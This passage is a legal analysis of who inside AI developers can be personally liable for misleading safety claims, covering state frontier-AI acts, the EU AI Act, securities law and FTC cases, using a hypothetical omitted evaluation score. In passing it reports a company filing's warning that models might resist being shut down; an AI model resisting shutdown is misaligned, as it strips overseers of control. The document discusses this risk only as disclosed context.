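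Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report material deviations from the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The lead auditor, who comes from outside the company, must sign the report to certify the results. This is the only signature that the text of any of the three acts requires. The report must also assess whether the company has made senior staff responsible for compliance and given them enough authority. The company must publish a redacted copy, which may help outsiders find out who was in charge of a disputed safety claim.

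### Can an employee be a "frontier developer"?

All three acts define a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. The California act does not define "person", but the New York and Illinois definitions include individuals and groups of people "acting in concert". Taken literally, these definitions might cover an engineer who typed the command that started a training run, or a chief executive who ordered it.

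The rest of each text makes this reading difficult. A frontier developer must publish reports on its own website, including a way to contact it. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against their employees, and both acts refer separately to a developer's officers and directors. These rules distinguish a developer from the people who work for it. Legislators more likely included individuals to cover somebody who trains a model without setting up a company. That is hardly realistic at present costs, but legislators often define "person" broadly without a particular case in mind.

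The penalties are an even bigger obstacle, because they apply only to large developers, which must have revenues above $500 million. The evaluator and the editor in the running example do not have revenues that high. But the acts also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any person who controls the developer or is under its control. If the chief executive controlled the company as its main owner, and a court accepted that she personally initiated the training, the company's revenue could put her over the threshold.

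This is probably the best textual argument for applying the main penalties to an individual, but it is weak. It would make the chief executive a second large frontier developer, with her own duty to publish a framework and, in Illinois, to hire an auditor. The argument would not work against an ordinary employee, who does not control the company.

New York and Illinois also allow a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a large frontier model and fails to correct false information in its registration. That wording might be slightly easier to apply to an individual. But the registration covers details such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a false test result in a system card would not trigger the penalty. An employee named as a contact does not become liable for what the company publishes.

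Staff can still be sued under other laws, because all three acts leave the duties and liabilities under those laws in place. The bank in the running example could sue the editor for fraud, and an attorney general could bring a separate case against an executive under an older consumer-protection law, as Texas did against Altman. The company's violation of a frontier AI law would not by itself prove either claim. Fraud, for example, requires scienter, while the company can violate the new laws through carelessness.

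### The EU AI Act

The European rule covers companies' statements to regulators, not to the public. Article 91 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for documents and other information to check compliance. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

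Pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), but an incomplete answer to a question from the Commission can fall under Article 101. If the Commission requested all the cyberattack results from the developer in the running example and received only the score of 6, the answer would be incomplete even if it misled nobody. The Commission would have to show at least negligence, for instance that the person who compiled the reply never asked the evaluator whether she had run other tests. A misleading card on the company's website is not an answer to a request, so Article 91 does not apply to it until the Commission asks for information.

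The act defines a provider as a natural or legal person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An individual could meet this definition, but an employee normally works on a model that the company sells under its own name. It is therefore harder to treat an employee as the developer under this definition than under the American ones.

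Article 91 mentions individuals only as representatives, with the people legally authorized to represent the company supplying the information on its behalf. Lawyers may also do so, but their client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If the chief executive in the running example sends the Commission a misleading answer, the Commission can fine the company under Article 101, but not her. She could still be personally liable under the law of an EU member state, for example if the answer were part of a fraud.

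### Connecticut's reports to officers and directors

Section 2 of Connecticut's S.B. 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires large developers to let employees who deal with serious model risks report dangers anonymously. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to set up the process. They must share each report and any updates on the investigation with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that Connecticut, unlike California and New York, does not require developers to have a safety framework.

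Pao and colleagues describe these documents as quarterly summaries of employees' reports, but the statute requires companies to share the reports themselves. This is better for a claimant because a summary can soften a warning. They point out that if a catastrophic AI event caused the share price to fall, investors could use the reports to allege that the company knew its public statements about risk were false. The reports may be even more useful against individuals. In a large company, it is often hard to prove that a particular executive knew about a particular test, and a record of who received which report can provide the missing evidence.

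In the running example, suppose the developer publishes its system card in March 2027. In April, the evaluator reports that the model scored 14 with better tools and that releasing it on the basis of the lower score endangers the public. The report should reach the chief executive and the director by July. It does not show what the chief executive knew when she approved the card in March. But if she tells investors in August that the model is below the danger threshold, they can point out that she had already received contrary evidence.

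She might reply that she never read the report. If she was too busy to read it, she was at most careless, but leaving it unopened because she suspected what it contained could be wilful blindness. The director would be in a similar position, but because he did not speak to investors, his liability would have to rest on some other duty he had failed to perform. A single anonymous report might be wrong, and an officer who looked into it and reasonably rejected it would have a good defence.

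The Connecticut reports have some gaps as evidence of a misrepresentation, because an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A complaint that a document is misleading is not enough. California and Illinois require large developers to share similar reports every quarter, and employees there can also report violations of the frontier AI law, which include misleading statements. New York's act has no comparable protection for employees who report dangers, according to Morrison Foerster.

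The Connecticut company must also withhold a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. This makes retaliation less likely but could weaken the evidence. If the evaluator accuses the chief executive of ordering the cut, the report should still go to the director but not to the chief executive, so investors could not use it to show that she knew about the higher score.

A company that fails to share the reports risks a penalty of only $1,000 per violation, and some executives might rather pay that than create an awkward record. But the state can ask a court to order the company to comply, and a missing quarterly report would be hard to explain to a judge if a catastrophe followed.

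### Enforcement and federal law

These laws have seen little enforcement so far. New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone for a false safety claim under their new acts until January 2027. California's ban has been in force longer, but no penalty under it appears to have been reported, in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute or any other. The state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may lead to the first court ruling on a frontier developer's safety claims. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined one for misleading information.

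A federal law could override the state rules. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

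California and New York let a developer follow a suitable federal standard for reporting safety incidents instead of the state's own, but their bans on misleading statements still apply. Illinois goes further and treats a developer that meets an approved federal standard as complying with its whole act. The standard must include equivalent independent audits, but the act does not explicitly require it to ban false statements. If Illinois approved a standard without such a ban, a developer could argue that the state's ban no longer applied to it. This would help the developer's staff much less than the company, because the fraud and consumer-protection laws that can make staff personally liable would still apply.

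## Who counts as the maker of a statement under securities law

Securities law applies to a safety claim when the claim influences people who buy or sell a developer's shares. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, covers deception in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, even if the deceptive statement is not in a financial report. In 2024 a federal court let the SEC pursue fraud claims against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over the security statement that the company had written for customers and posted on its website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, according to the law firm Frantz Ward's article *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026).

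Private claimants can use the rule only if they bought or sold securities. The bank in the running example bought a model, so it would have to rely on ordinary fraud law. Shareholders of a listed company have one advantage over the bank. They can sue over a system card they never read, because courts presume that the share price in an efficient market reflects the company's public statements. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023, though the count is not limited to disputes about safety.

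Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, so Frantz Ward is wrong about fraud when it writes that the securities exposure "does not apply directly" to privately held organisations. However, an investor in a private company normally has to show that she relied on the false statement. Most frontier developers have raised billions of dollars privately, so investors could have had claims long before any of these companies listed its shares.

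### Making a statement

An investor who sues an individual under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on false and misleading statements, must show that the person "made" the statement. The U.S. Supreme Court defined the word narrowly in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Janus Capital Management advised and administered a family of mutual funds and helped write their prospectuses. The prospectuses gave the impression that the funds would discourage market timing, a form of rapid trading that harms long-term investors. In 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that Janus had secretly permitted it, and the share price of Janus's parent company fell by nearly a quarter. The parent's shareholders sued the parent and the adviser.

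In Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against investors who had sued a fund adviser over allegedly false statements in the funds' prospectuses. The majority held that the maker of a statement is "the person or entity with ultimate authority over the statement", including what it says and whether and how to communicate it. A legally separate entity with its own board owned the funds and had issued the prospectuses. Justice Thomas compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may choose every word but does not control what the speaker finally says. He added that a name on a statement is normally strong evidence of who made it.

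Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that this definition could leave nobody liable. A dishonest manager might write a false prospectus and deceive the board that issues it. The board would then lack scienter, and the manager would not be the maker.

*Janus* concerned two separate companies and left some doubt about how its ruling applies to people inside one company. Lower courts have generally accepted that a statement can have more than one maker, so an executive who signs a company's report can be liable along with the company. An executive who speaks to investors in her own words is more clearly a maker. Drafting a document for somebody else's approval is usually not enough to make the drafter its maker.

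### Passing on a false statement

Eight years later, in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court closed part of the gap. Francis Lorenzo worked at a small brokerage whose client, Waste2Energy, was trying to sell $15 million of debt. Shortly after the client disclosed that its main assets were worthless, Lorenzo told two potential investors by email that it had $10 million in "confirmed assets". His boss had supplied the text, but Lorenzo sent the emails under his own name and invited the recipients to call him with questions.

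Lorenzo argued that his boss was the maker, and the Court accepted for this case that Lorenzo was not. It still upheld his liability, by six votes to two, under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Anyone who knowingly sends investors a false statement with intent to defraud them can violate those parts, even if someone else wrote it. The Court noted that liability would typically be inappropriate for people only marginally involved, such as a mailroom clerk. The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

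Lorenzo had chosen to send the message to investors, which goes beyond helping to prepare it. In *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that misstatements and omissions alone still do not amount to a fraudulent scheme, and required something more, such as dissemination. Otherwise, claimants could avoid the *Janus* test by calling every misleading document a scheme.

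### Helping and controlling

People who help somebody else commit securities fraud are aiders and abettors. Private investors cannot sue them under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994) that the underlying statute does not provide for such suits. Congress responded in 1995 by giving the SEC the power to bring these cases, and in 2010 it extended that power to reckless assistance. The SEC must prove that somebody committed a violation and that the defendant knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help. People who draft and edit documents therefore face much more risk from the SEC than from private investors, if the SEC chooses to act. But if everyone who could have violated the rule was innocent, there is no violation to aid, which was part of Breyer's objection.

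Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act makes a person who controls a violator liable to the same extent as the violator, unless she acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Control broadly means the power to direct a company's management and policies, so a chief executive or dominant shareholder is an obvious target and an ordinary board member is not. The claimant does not have to show that the controlling person made any statement.

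Courts disagree about how much fault section 20(a) requires. The federal appeals court in New York requires the claimant to show that the controlling person culpably took part in the fraud. The federal appeals court that covers California requires the claimant to show only control and a violation, and the defendant must then prove good faith to avoid liability. The difference matters for AI companies because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

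### Section 11 and public offerings

Investors have to prove less under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, than under Rule 10b-5. People who buy shares sold under a misleading registration statement, usually a Form S-1, do not have to prove scienter or, normally, reliance. The company has almost no defence beyond showing that the statement was accurate or immaterial, that the buyer knew the truth, or that something else caused the loss.

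The section also makes individuals liable, including everyone who signed the registration statement and everyone who was a director when the company filed it, whether or not they signed. Experts are liable too, but only for the parts or reports that the document attributes to them with their consent. The statute names engineers, along with accountants and appraisers. That wording could cover an AI evaluator whose test report a company uses in its offering, although the drafters in 1933 had in mind people such as mining engineers.

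Unlike the company, these people have a due diligence defense. They can avoid liability by proving that, after a reasonable investigation, they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it. For a part written by a named expert, everyone else needs to prove only that they had no reasonable ground to disbelieve it. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the plaintiff.

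The defence can be demanding. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), one defendant was a banker who had joined the company's board about a month before the offering. He had asked around about its reputation and accepted its managers' assurances. A federal court in New York held that he could not rely on those assurances without checking them. Insurers and companies normally pay to settle claims under the section, but in 2005 former outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom contributed millions of dollars of their own money.

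### The developers' filings

Anthropic has made a public offering, but OpenAI has not. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially with the SEC, and KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Altman has since ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" given the concern about AI safety. A confidential draft creates no liability under section 11 because it never takes effect in that form. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026, so its directors are already subject to section 11.

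Anthropic (2026) announced its own filing on 26 October. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. The Securities Act requires the chief executive, the top finance and accounting officers and a majority of the board to sign such a filing, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had to sign. The seven-member board includes his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and the board's chair, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. If a disputed statement concerned model safety, a court would probably expect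 more from those two than from other outside directors, because judges take account of a director's role.

The filing contains far more warnings than assurances. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the risk section at 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX devoted 38 pages to risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down and could develop faster than its safety measures. It also warns that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement calls, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarizes these passages. Among the assurances, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) highlights the claim that the company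 has strict guardrails and special access programmes designed to block misuse.

The warnings protect the people who signed the filing, because investors cannot easily complain about a danger that the company described at length. But a warning that something "may" happen can itself be a half-truth if it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had left its general warnings about data security unchanged after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic warns that its safeguards could be "inadvertently disabled", in NDTV Profit's paraphrase. If staff knew of a serious instance when the filing took effect and the filing omitted it, an investor could argue that the warning was misleading. The company did disclose some incidents, including one in September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's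 coding tool against about 30 targets.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal business. He may be right, but this is mainly a complaint about emphasis, and a section 11 claimant needs a particular statement that was false or misleading. A filing that mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" gives investors fair notice of the general danger.

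Section 11 damages are measured from no higher than the offering price. If a false safety claim caused the shares to fall to $60, a buyer who had paid the $83 offering price could recover $23 a share, as could one who had paid $111.50 on the first day. For all 980 million shares, the total would be about $22.5 billion. The real figure would be much lower, partly because the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Those shares presumably did not come from the offering, and once they mix with the others on the exchange, a later buyer may be unable to show which kind she bought.

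Anthropic's unusual structure also complicates the question of who controls it, which matters under section 20(a) and under section 15 of the Securities Act, the equivalent rule for violations of section 11. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. A claimant could most easily argue that Dario Amodei controls the company, since he also runs it. The argument would be harder to make about a co-founder who has only a share of the founders' joint vote, or about a single trustee.

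Amodei made another safety claim on the day of the listing, promising that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company distributed the message in his name, so he is almost certainly a maker of it under *Janus*. People who bought in the offering cannot have relied on it, because the shares were priced the evening before, but people who bought on the exchange afterwards might have. Investors might also compare the promise with the filing, which Mowshowitz reads as committing Anthropic to slow the pace of the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. The two are compatible if the promise means testing each model until the company is confident in it, and the filing means slowing the whole field.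 In any case, an investor would have to show that Amodei did not mean the promise when he made it.

### Nate and Joonko

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over a claim about the safety of an AI model. The nearest American cases concern founders of two private start-ups. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the software automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed them instead. The SEC brought a parallel civil suit.

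Ilit Raz founded Joonko, which claimed to use AI to help employers find job candidates from under-represented groups. In June 2024 prosecutors charged her with the same two offences, and the SEC sued her. The SEC alleged that she defrauded investors of at least $21 million by lying about Joonko's customers, revenue and number of candidates, and that she used forged bank statements and contracts to support the lies. Neither set of charges established that the defendant had committed fraud.

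The Nate case was about what the product did, and the Joonko case was mostly about how well the business was doing. Neither was about safety. Both founders allegedly spoke to investors themselves, so prosecutors did not need a subtle theory about who made the statements. The facts were also unusually simple. It is easier to establish whether a purchase went through without a human than whether a model is dangerous, which can depend on which tools the evaluator gave it. The cases do show that a company's private status does not protect its founder from prosecution, and that prosecutors will treat a false claim about an AI system as ordinary investor fraud.

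### The five people in the running example

Suppose first that the developer is still private and the chief executive tells potential investors that the model is below the danger threshold. She is the maker of that statement. She is probably also a maker of the system card, along with the company, because she approved its content and release. Even if a court saw the company as the card's only maker, plaintiffs could sue her under section 20(a). Her best defence is that she never saw the score of 14.

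The editor caused the card to mislead, but he is probably not its maker, since the chief executive could have restored the missing result or refused to publish. That would change if her approval was a formality and he actually decided what was published. If he also emailed the card to investors, knowing that it would deceive them, his conduct would be close to Lorenzo's. If he only removed the result, private investors would be unlikely to succeed against him, and the SEC would have to charge him with aiding someone else's violation. If he hid the score of 14 from everyone above him, the SEC might struggle to find such a violation, unless the law attributes his knowledge to the company. The *Janus* test does not apply when the bank sues for ordinary fraud, so a customer could have a better claim against the editor than a shareholder does.

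Neither the evaluator nor the safety lead did anything deceptive, but the safety lead could still face liability later. If she presents the published card to investors, knowing what the editor removed, she is passing on a half-truth and perhaps making one of her own. Her honest draft would then count against her because it proves she knew about the second result.

The director faces the least risk while the company is private, because reading a summary is not making a statement and one board member among several does not ordinarily control a company. If the company goes public and writes in its registration statement that the model is below the threshold, he is liable under section 11 unless he can prove that he made a reasonable investigation. He can hardly prove that if the summary he read gave both scores. If it gave only the score of 6, he would have to explain what he did to check it,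 for example whether he asked if anyone had repeated the test with better tools. The editor is not liable under section 11 unless he signed the registration statement or belongs to one of the other groups listed in that section.

### Long lists of contributors

Some system cards and technical reports credit hundreds of people. *Janus* treats attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement, but the name that counts is that of whoever appears to be speaking. If the developer's card ended with 300 names, readers would still take it to be the company's statement, because a list of contributors gives credit for work. An investor might argue that everyone listed had put their name to the statement, but hardly any of them could have stopped its publication or changed a sentence outside their own part.

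Such a list also does not make anyone an expert under section 11. For that, the registration statement would have to name the person, with her written consent, as having prepared or certified part of it or a report used in connection with it. Agreeing to appear in a system card does not count as that consent. If the company's lawyers ask an employee for a separate consent so that they can cite her test results in an offering, she should take the request seriously, because signing it could make her liable to every buyer who can trace shares to the offering.

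A more detailed list has more legal weight. An entry that credits one person with "cyberattack evaluations" and another with "final review" does not make either of them a maker, but a claimant can use it to decide whose messages to request. It may also help the SEC identify who gave substantial assistance. The 298 others are protected mainly because they did not know about the missing result.

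## Participation and control in consumer-protection cases

The editor in the running example would probably escape a private securities suit because he was not the maker of the system card. Consumer-protection law does not require a defendant to be the maker of the statement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive, and it counts business customers such as the bank as consumers.

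### The FTC's test for individuals

Courts often trace the test for individual liability to *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a case about a company that sold misleading holiday vouchers by telephone. Once the FTC proves that a company deceived consumers, it can obtain an order against any individual who directly took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make that individual pay, the FTC must also show that they knew about the misrepresentation, were recklessly indifferent to whether the statement was true, or were wilfully blind.

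Authority to control is easy to show in a small company. In *FTC v. Publishing Clearing House* (1997), the president of a telemarketing firm argued that she held the post in name only, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decided that her title and her power to sign documents were enough to show control. The same reasoning is harder to apply in a large company, where a senior executive is formally in charge of many things she never looks at, but it can still succeed. In September 2025, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that two Amazon executives would be personally liable if the FTC proved at trial that the company had tricked people into subscribing to Prime. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion later that month, before a jury could decide.

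In *FTC v. Ross* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected Kristy Ross's request to adopt a stricter standard from securities-fraud cases, under which the FTC would have had to prove that she was aware of the fraud. Ross was a vice-president of a company whose internet advertisements ran fake scans of people's computers, reported dangerous files that did not exist and offered software to remove them. The court upheld a judgment that made her liable, together with other defendants, for about $163 million.

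Like Ross, the editor in the running example took part directly. He cut the second result, so a court could order him not to do such a thing again even if he honestly thought the two tests were duplicates. He would have to pay only if he knew that the card would mislead customers or was recklessly indifferent to whether it did. The chief executive had authority over the card, so the FTC could seek an order against her even if she had never heard of the score of 14, but in that case it could not make her pay. To get the order, it would also have to persuade the judge that there was some danger of a repeat, which is harder if she corrected the card as soon as she learned of the omission.

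The evaluator reported both results and had no say over the card, so she meets neither part of the test. The safety lead helped produce the card but had no part in the omission that made it deceptive. If she saw the final version and could have blocked it, the FTC might argue that she had authority to control the deception. The argument against the director is weaker, since he has one vote among several and does not run the business.

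### How the Supreme Court limited repayment

Until 2021 the FTC usually recovered consumers' money by going straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section allows courts to issue permanent injunctions, and lower courts had long read it as allowing them to order repayment too. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) ended the practice. Scott Tucker, a defendant in the case, controlled companies that made more than five million short-term loans online. Borrowers who did not read the fine print expected to repay once, but the loans renewed automatically and the companies kept taking fees. A court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) allows courts to stop future conduct but not to order payment for past conduct.

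The FTC can still recover money by a slower route. It must start an administrative case against the practice within three years of the deception, and win it. It can then sue for repayment, but it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can skip the administrative case if a company broke an FTC rule or certain statutes, as it alleged in the Amazon suit, but it does not appear to have a rule about AI safety claims. If it brought a case over the card in the running example, it could therefore get an order against the editor fairly quickly, while the bank might wait years for repayment.

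The *AMG* ruling protected individuals less than the size of the cancelled payment suggests. Tucker was by then serving a prison sentence of more than 16 years over the same lending business. Ross asked the courts to set aside her judgment in light of the ruling, but the appeals court refused in 2023. State attorneys general also kept their powers, because the Supreme Court was interpreting only the federal act. Many can seek a penalty in their first case against a defendant, which makes them a more immediate financial threat to an AI executive than the FTC.

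### Drizly and Evolv

An order that requires no payment can still burden a person if it continues to apply when they change jobs. In October 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Drizly had assured customers that it used standard security practices, but in 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million of them. The company had been warned in 2018, when an employee posted login details online and outsiders used them to mine cryptocurrency on Drizly's servers. The FTC alleged that Rellas had hired senior executives for areas such as finance and marketing but nobody senior to take charge of security.

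The order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any later company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. This requirement still applies, although Drizly's owner, Uber, closed Drizly in 2024. Neither Drizly nor Rellas paid a fine.

Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas, its chief executive. She thought the FTC was substituting its own judgement for his about where he should direct his attention. Her objection has some force, because a chief executive cannot supervise everything and a neglected risk looks obvious in hindsight. It is weaker where a company has already had a warning, as Drizly had in 2018. It would also be weaker in a case against the head of an AI developer who has told the public that testing for danger is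 one of the company's main tasks.

The FTC's case against Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, is closer to AI safety claims, and the FTC sued only the company. Evolv advertised that its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, and it sold many of them to schools. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, false alarms increased. As with the cyberattack tests in the running example, the result depended heavily on the settings, which short marketing claims leave out. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

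Lina Khan chaired the FTC in both cases, so a change of leadership does not explain the difference. The FTC does not seem to have given a reason. Evolv's board had dismissed its chief executive about a month before the settlement, which may have made an order against him seem less urgent, although the *Drizly* order was designed for executives who leave. Because both companies settled, no judge decided whether Rellas met the test or whether an Evolv executive would have, so the cases are better evidence of what the FTC may ask for than of what a court would grant.

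An order modelled on *Drizly* could be serious for AI executives because they often leave one developer to found or join another. If the chief executive in the running example accepted such an order, she might have to ensure that every developer she later led published all test results above its danger threshold. She would personally risk penalties if any of them did not.

### Florida's theory of participation

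Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to hold an AI executive personally liable for safety claims under consumer law. It relies partly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and courts applying that act must give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5 of the FTC Act. The standard for individual liability is not quite settled. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court required the claimant to allege that the individual directly participated in the wrongdoing. Federal judges have also accepted authority to control the wrongdoing as a basis for liability in cases that Florida and the FTC brought jointly.

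The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges both participation and control. Paragraph 28 alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated in creating, directing, delivering, or approving" the deceptive conduct, and that he generally controlled and ratified it. Paragraph 15 alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, development, safety policies and deployment, and paragraph 42 that he chose which features went into production. Paragraph 7 calls his conduct reckless and wilful. These passages match the legal test closely, but they contain no dates or documents. Most of them would fit any chief executive who takes an interest in the product, so if they were enough, a chief executive could be liable as a participant for little more than holding the job.

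The state therefore depends on its more specific allegations. At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman allegedly assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4 model. When the directors asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. He also allegedly failed to mention that the company had released a product without completing a required safety review. In 2023, according to the complaint, he told OpenAI's president that legal advice was that a new model did not need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

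If these accounts are accurate, Altman misdescribed the company's safety approvals twice. Consumer-protection law covers deception in trade, and he was speaking to directors and a colleague rather than to consumers, so the two statements are not violations in themselves. The state could still use them as evidence, because they suggest that Altman dealt with safety approvals himself, and the first suggests that he learned in late 2022 that some were missing. To use this evidence against him, the state needs a public statement that he approved or controlled and that was misleading because of the missing approvals.

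The complaint's sources are also a weakness for now. It takes both episodes from an April 2026 New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. The state can start a lawsuit with a magazine article, but it generally needs other evidence to prove its claims. It would have to call the people who were present as witnesses, or obtain the board's minutes and the general counsel's message.

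### The release of GPT-4o

The allegation closest to personal participation concerns GPT-4o, the model behind several of the deaths and injuries that the complaint describes. In early 2024 OpenAI allegedly learned that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved its own launch to the day before. It then tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months the state considers necessary. Safety staff demanded more time, but "Altman personally overruled them". OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, later admitted that its testing had been "squeezed".

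An executive who overrules staff has clearly taken part in a decision, but the complaint offers little support for its claim that Altman did so. Immediately after making the claim, it quotes an employee who objected that "they" had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The quotation supports the allegation of a rushed release but does not identify who rushed it. A message from Altman refusing the extra time, if one exists, would settle the point.

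An order to cut testing short, even if proven, would not by itself be a misrepresentation, because a company may test a product for one week and say so. The deception count links the testing to a misrepresentation by alleging that the defendants falsely claimed ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. "Adequate" is an opinion, but under the reasoning in *Omnicare* a reader may assume that the company had a proper basis for it. If Altman refused his experts' request for more time and then approved a public assurance that the testing was sufficient, the state would have a good case against him. If colleagues wrote the assurance without him, the state would have to rely on his authority to control what they published.

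Much of the remaining material about Altman is less useful. Thirty-one paragraphs describe his career, including employees' attempts to oust him from his first company and a former board member's testimony that he had created a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. Courts generally do not allow evidence of a person's bad character to prove that he behaved the same way on a particular occasion. The testimony would matter more if the witness could describe a specific safety claim that Altman knew was false.

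The complaint quotes a 2015 interview in which he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The quote is evidence that he knew of the most extreme dangers, but it also makes it harder to argue that he deceived the public about them, because he was warning of them publicly. The state has a stronger case on everyday risks, because someone who has heard that AI might destroy humanity may still believe that a homework assistant is safe for a 14-year-old.

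### Nine counts out of ten

Altman is a defendant in every count except the one for fraudulent misrepresentation:

| Count | Claim | Names Altman? | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair and immoral practices | Yes | "Knew or should have known", for a penalty |
| II | Unconscionable practices | Yes | As in count I |
| III | Deceptive practices | Yes | As in count I |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | Yes | As in count I |
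| V | Negligence | Yes | Lack of reasonable care |
| VI | Gross negligence | Yes | Conscious disregard of a serious danger |
| VII | Strict liability for a defective design | Yes | None |
| VIII | Strict liability for failure to warn | Yes | A danger that was known or could have been known |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | No, OpenAI only | Scienter |
| X | Public nuisance | Yes | Unreasonable conduct |

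Florida left Altman out of count IX, the fraud count, but count III accuses him of deceiving consumers, not just of carelessness, and the state can win that count without proving scienter. The state probably left him out of the fraud count because its main example is a company slogan, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn. Florida requires claimants to describe fraud in detail, so the state would have had to explain what Altman had to do with the post. The fraud count is weak even against OpenAI in one respect, because it alleges that the company knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and "should have known" describes negligence, which is not enough for fraud.

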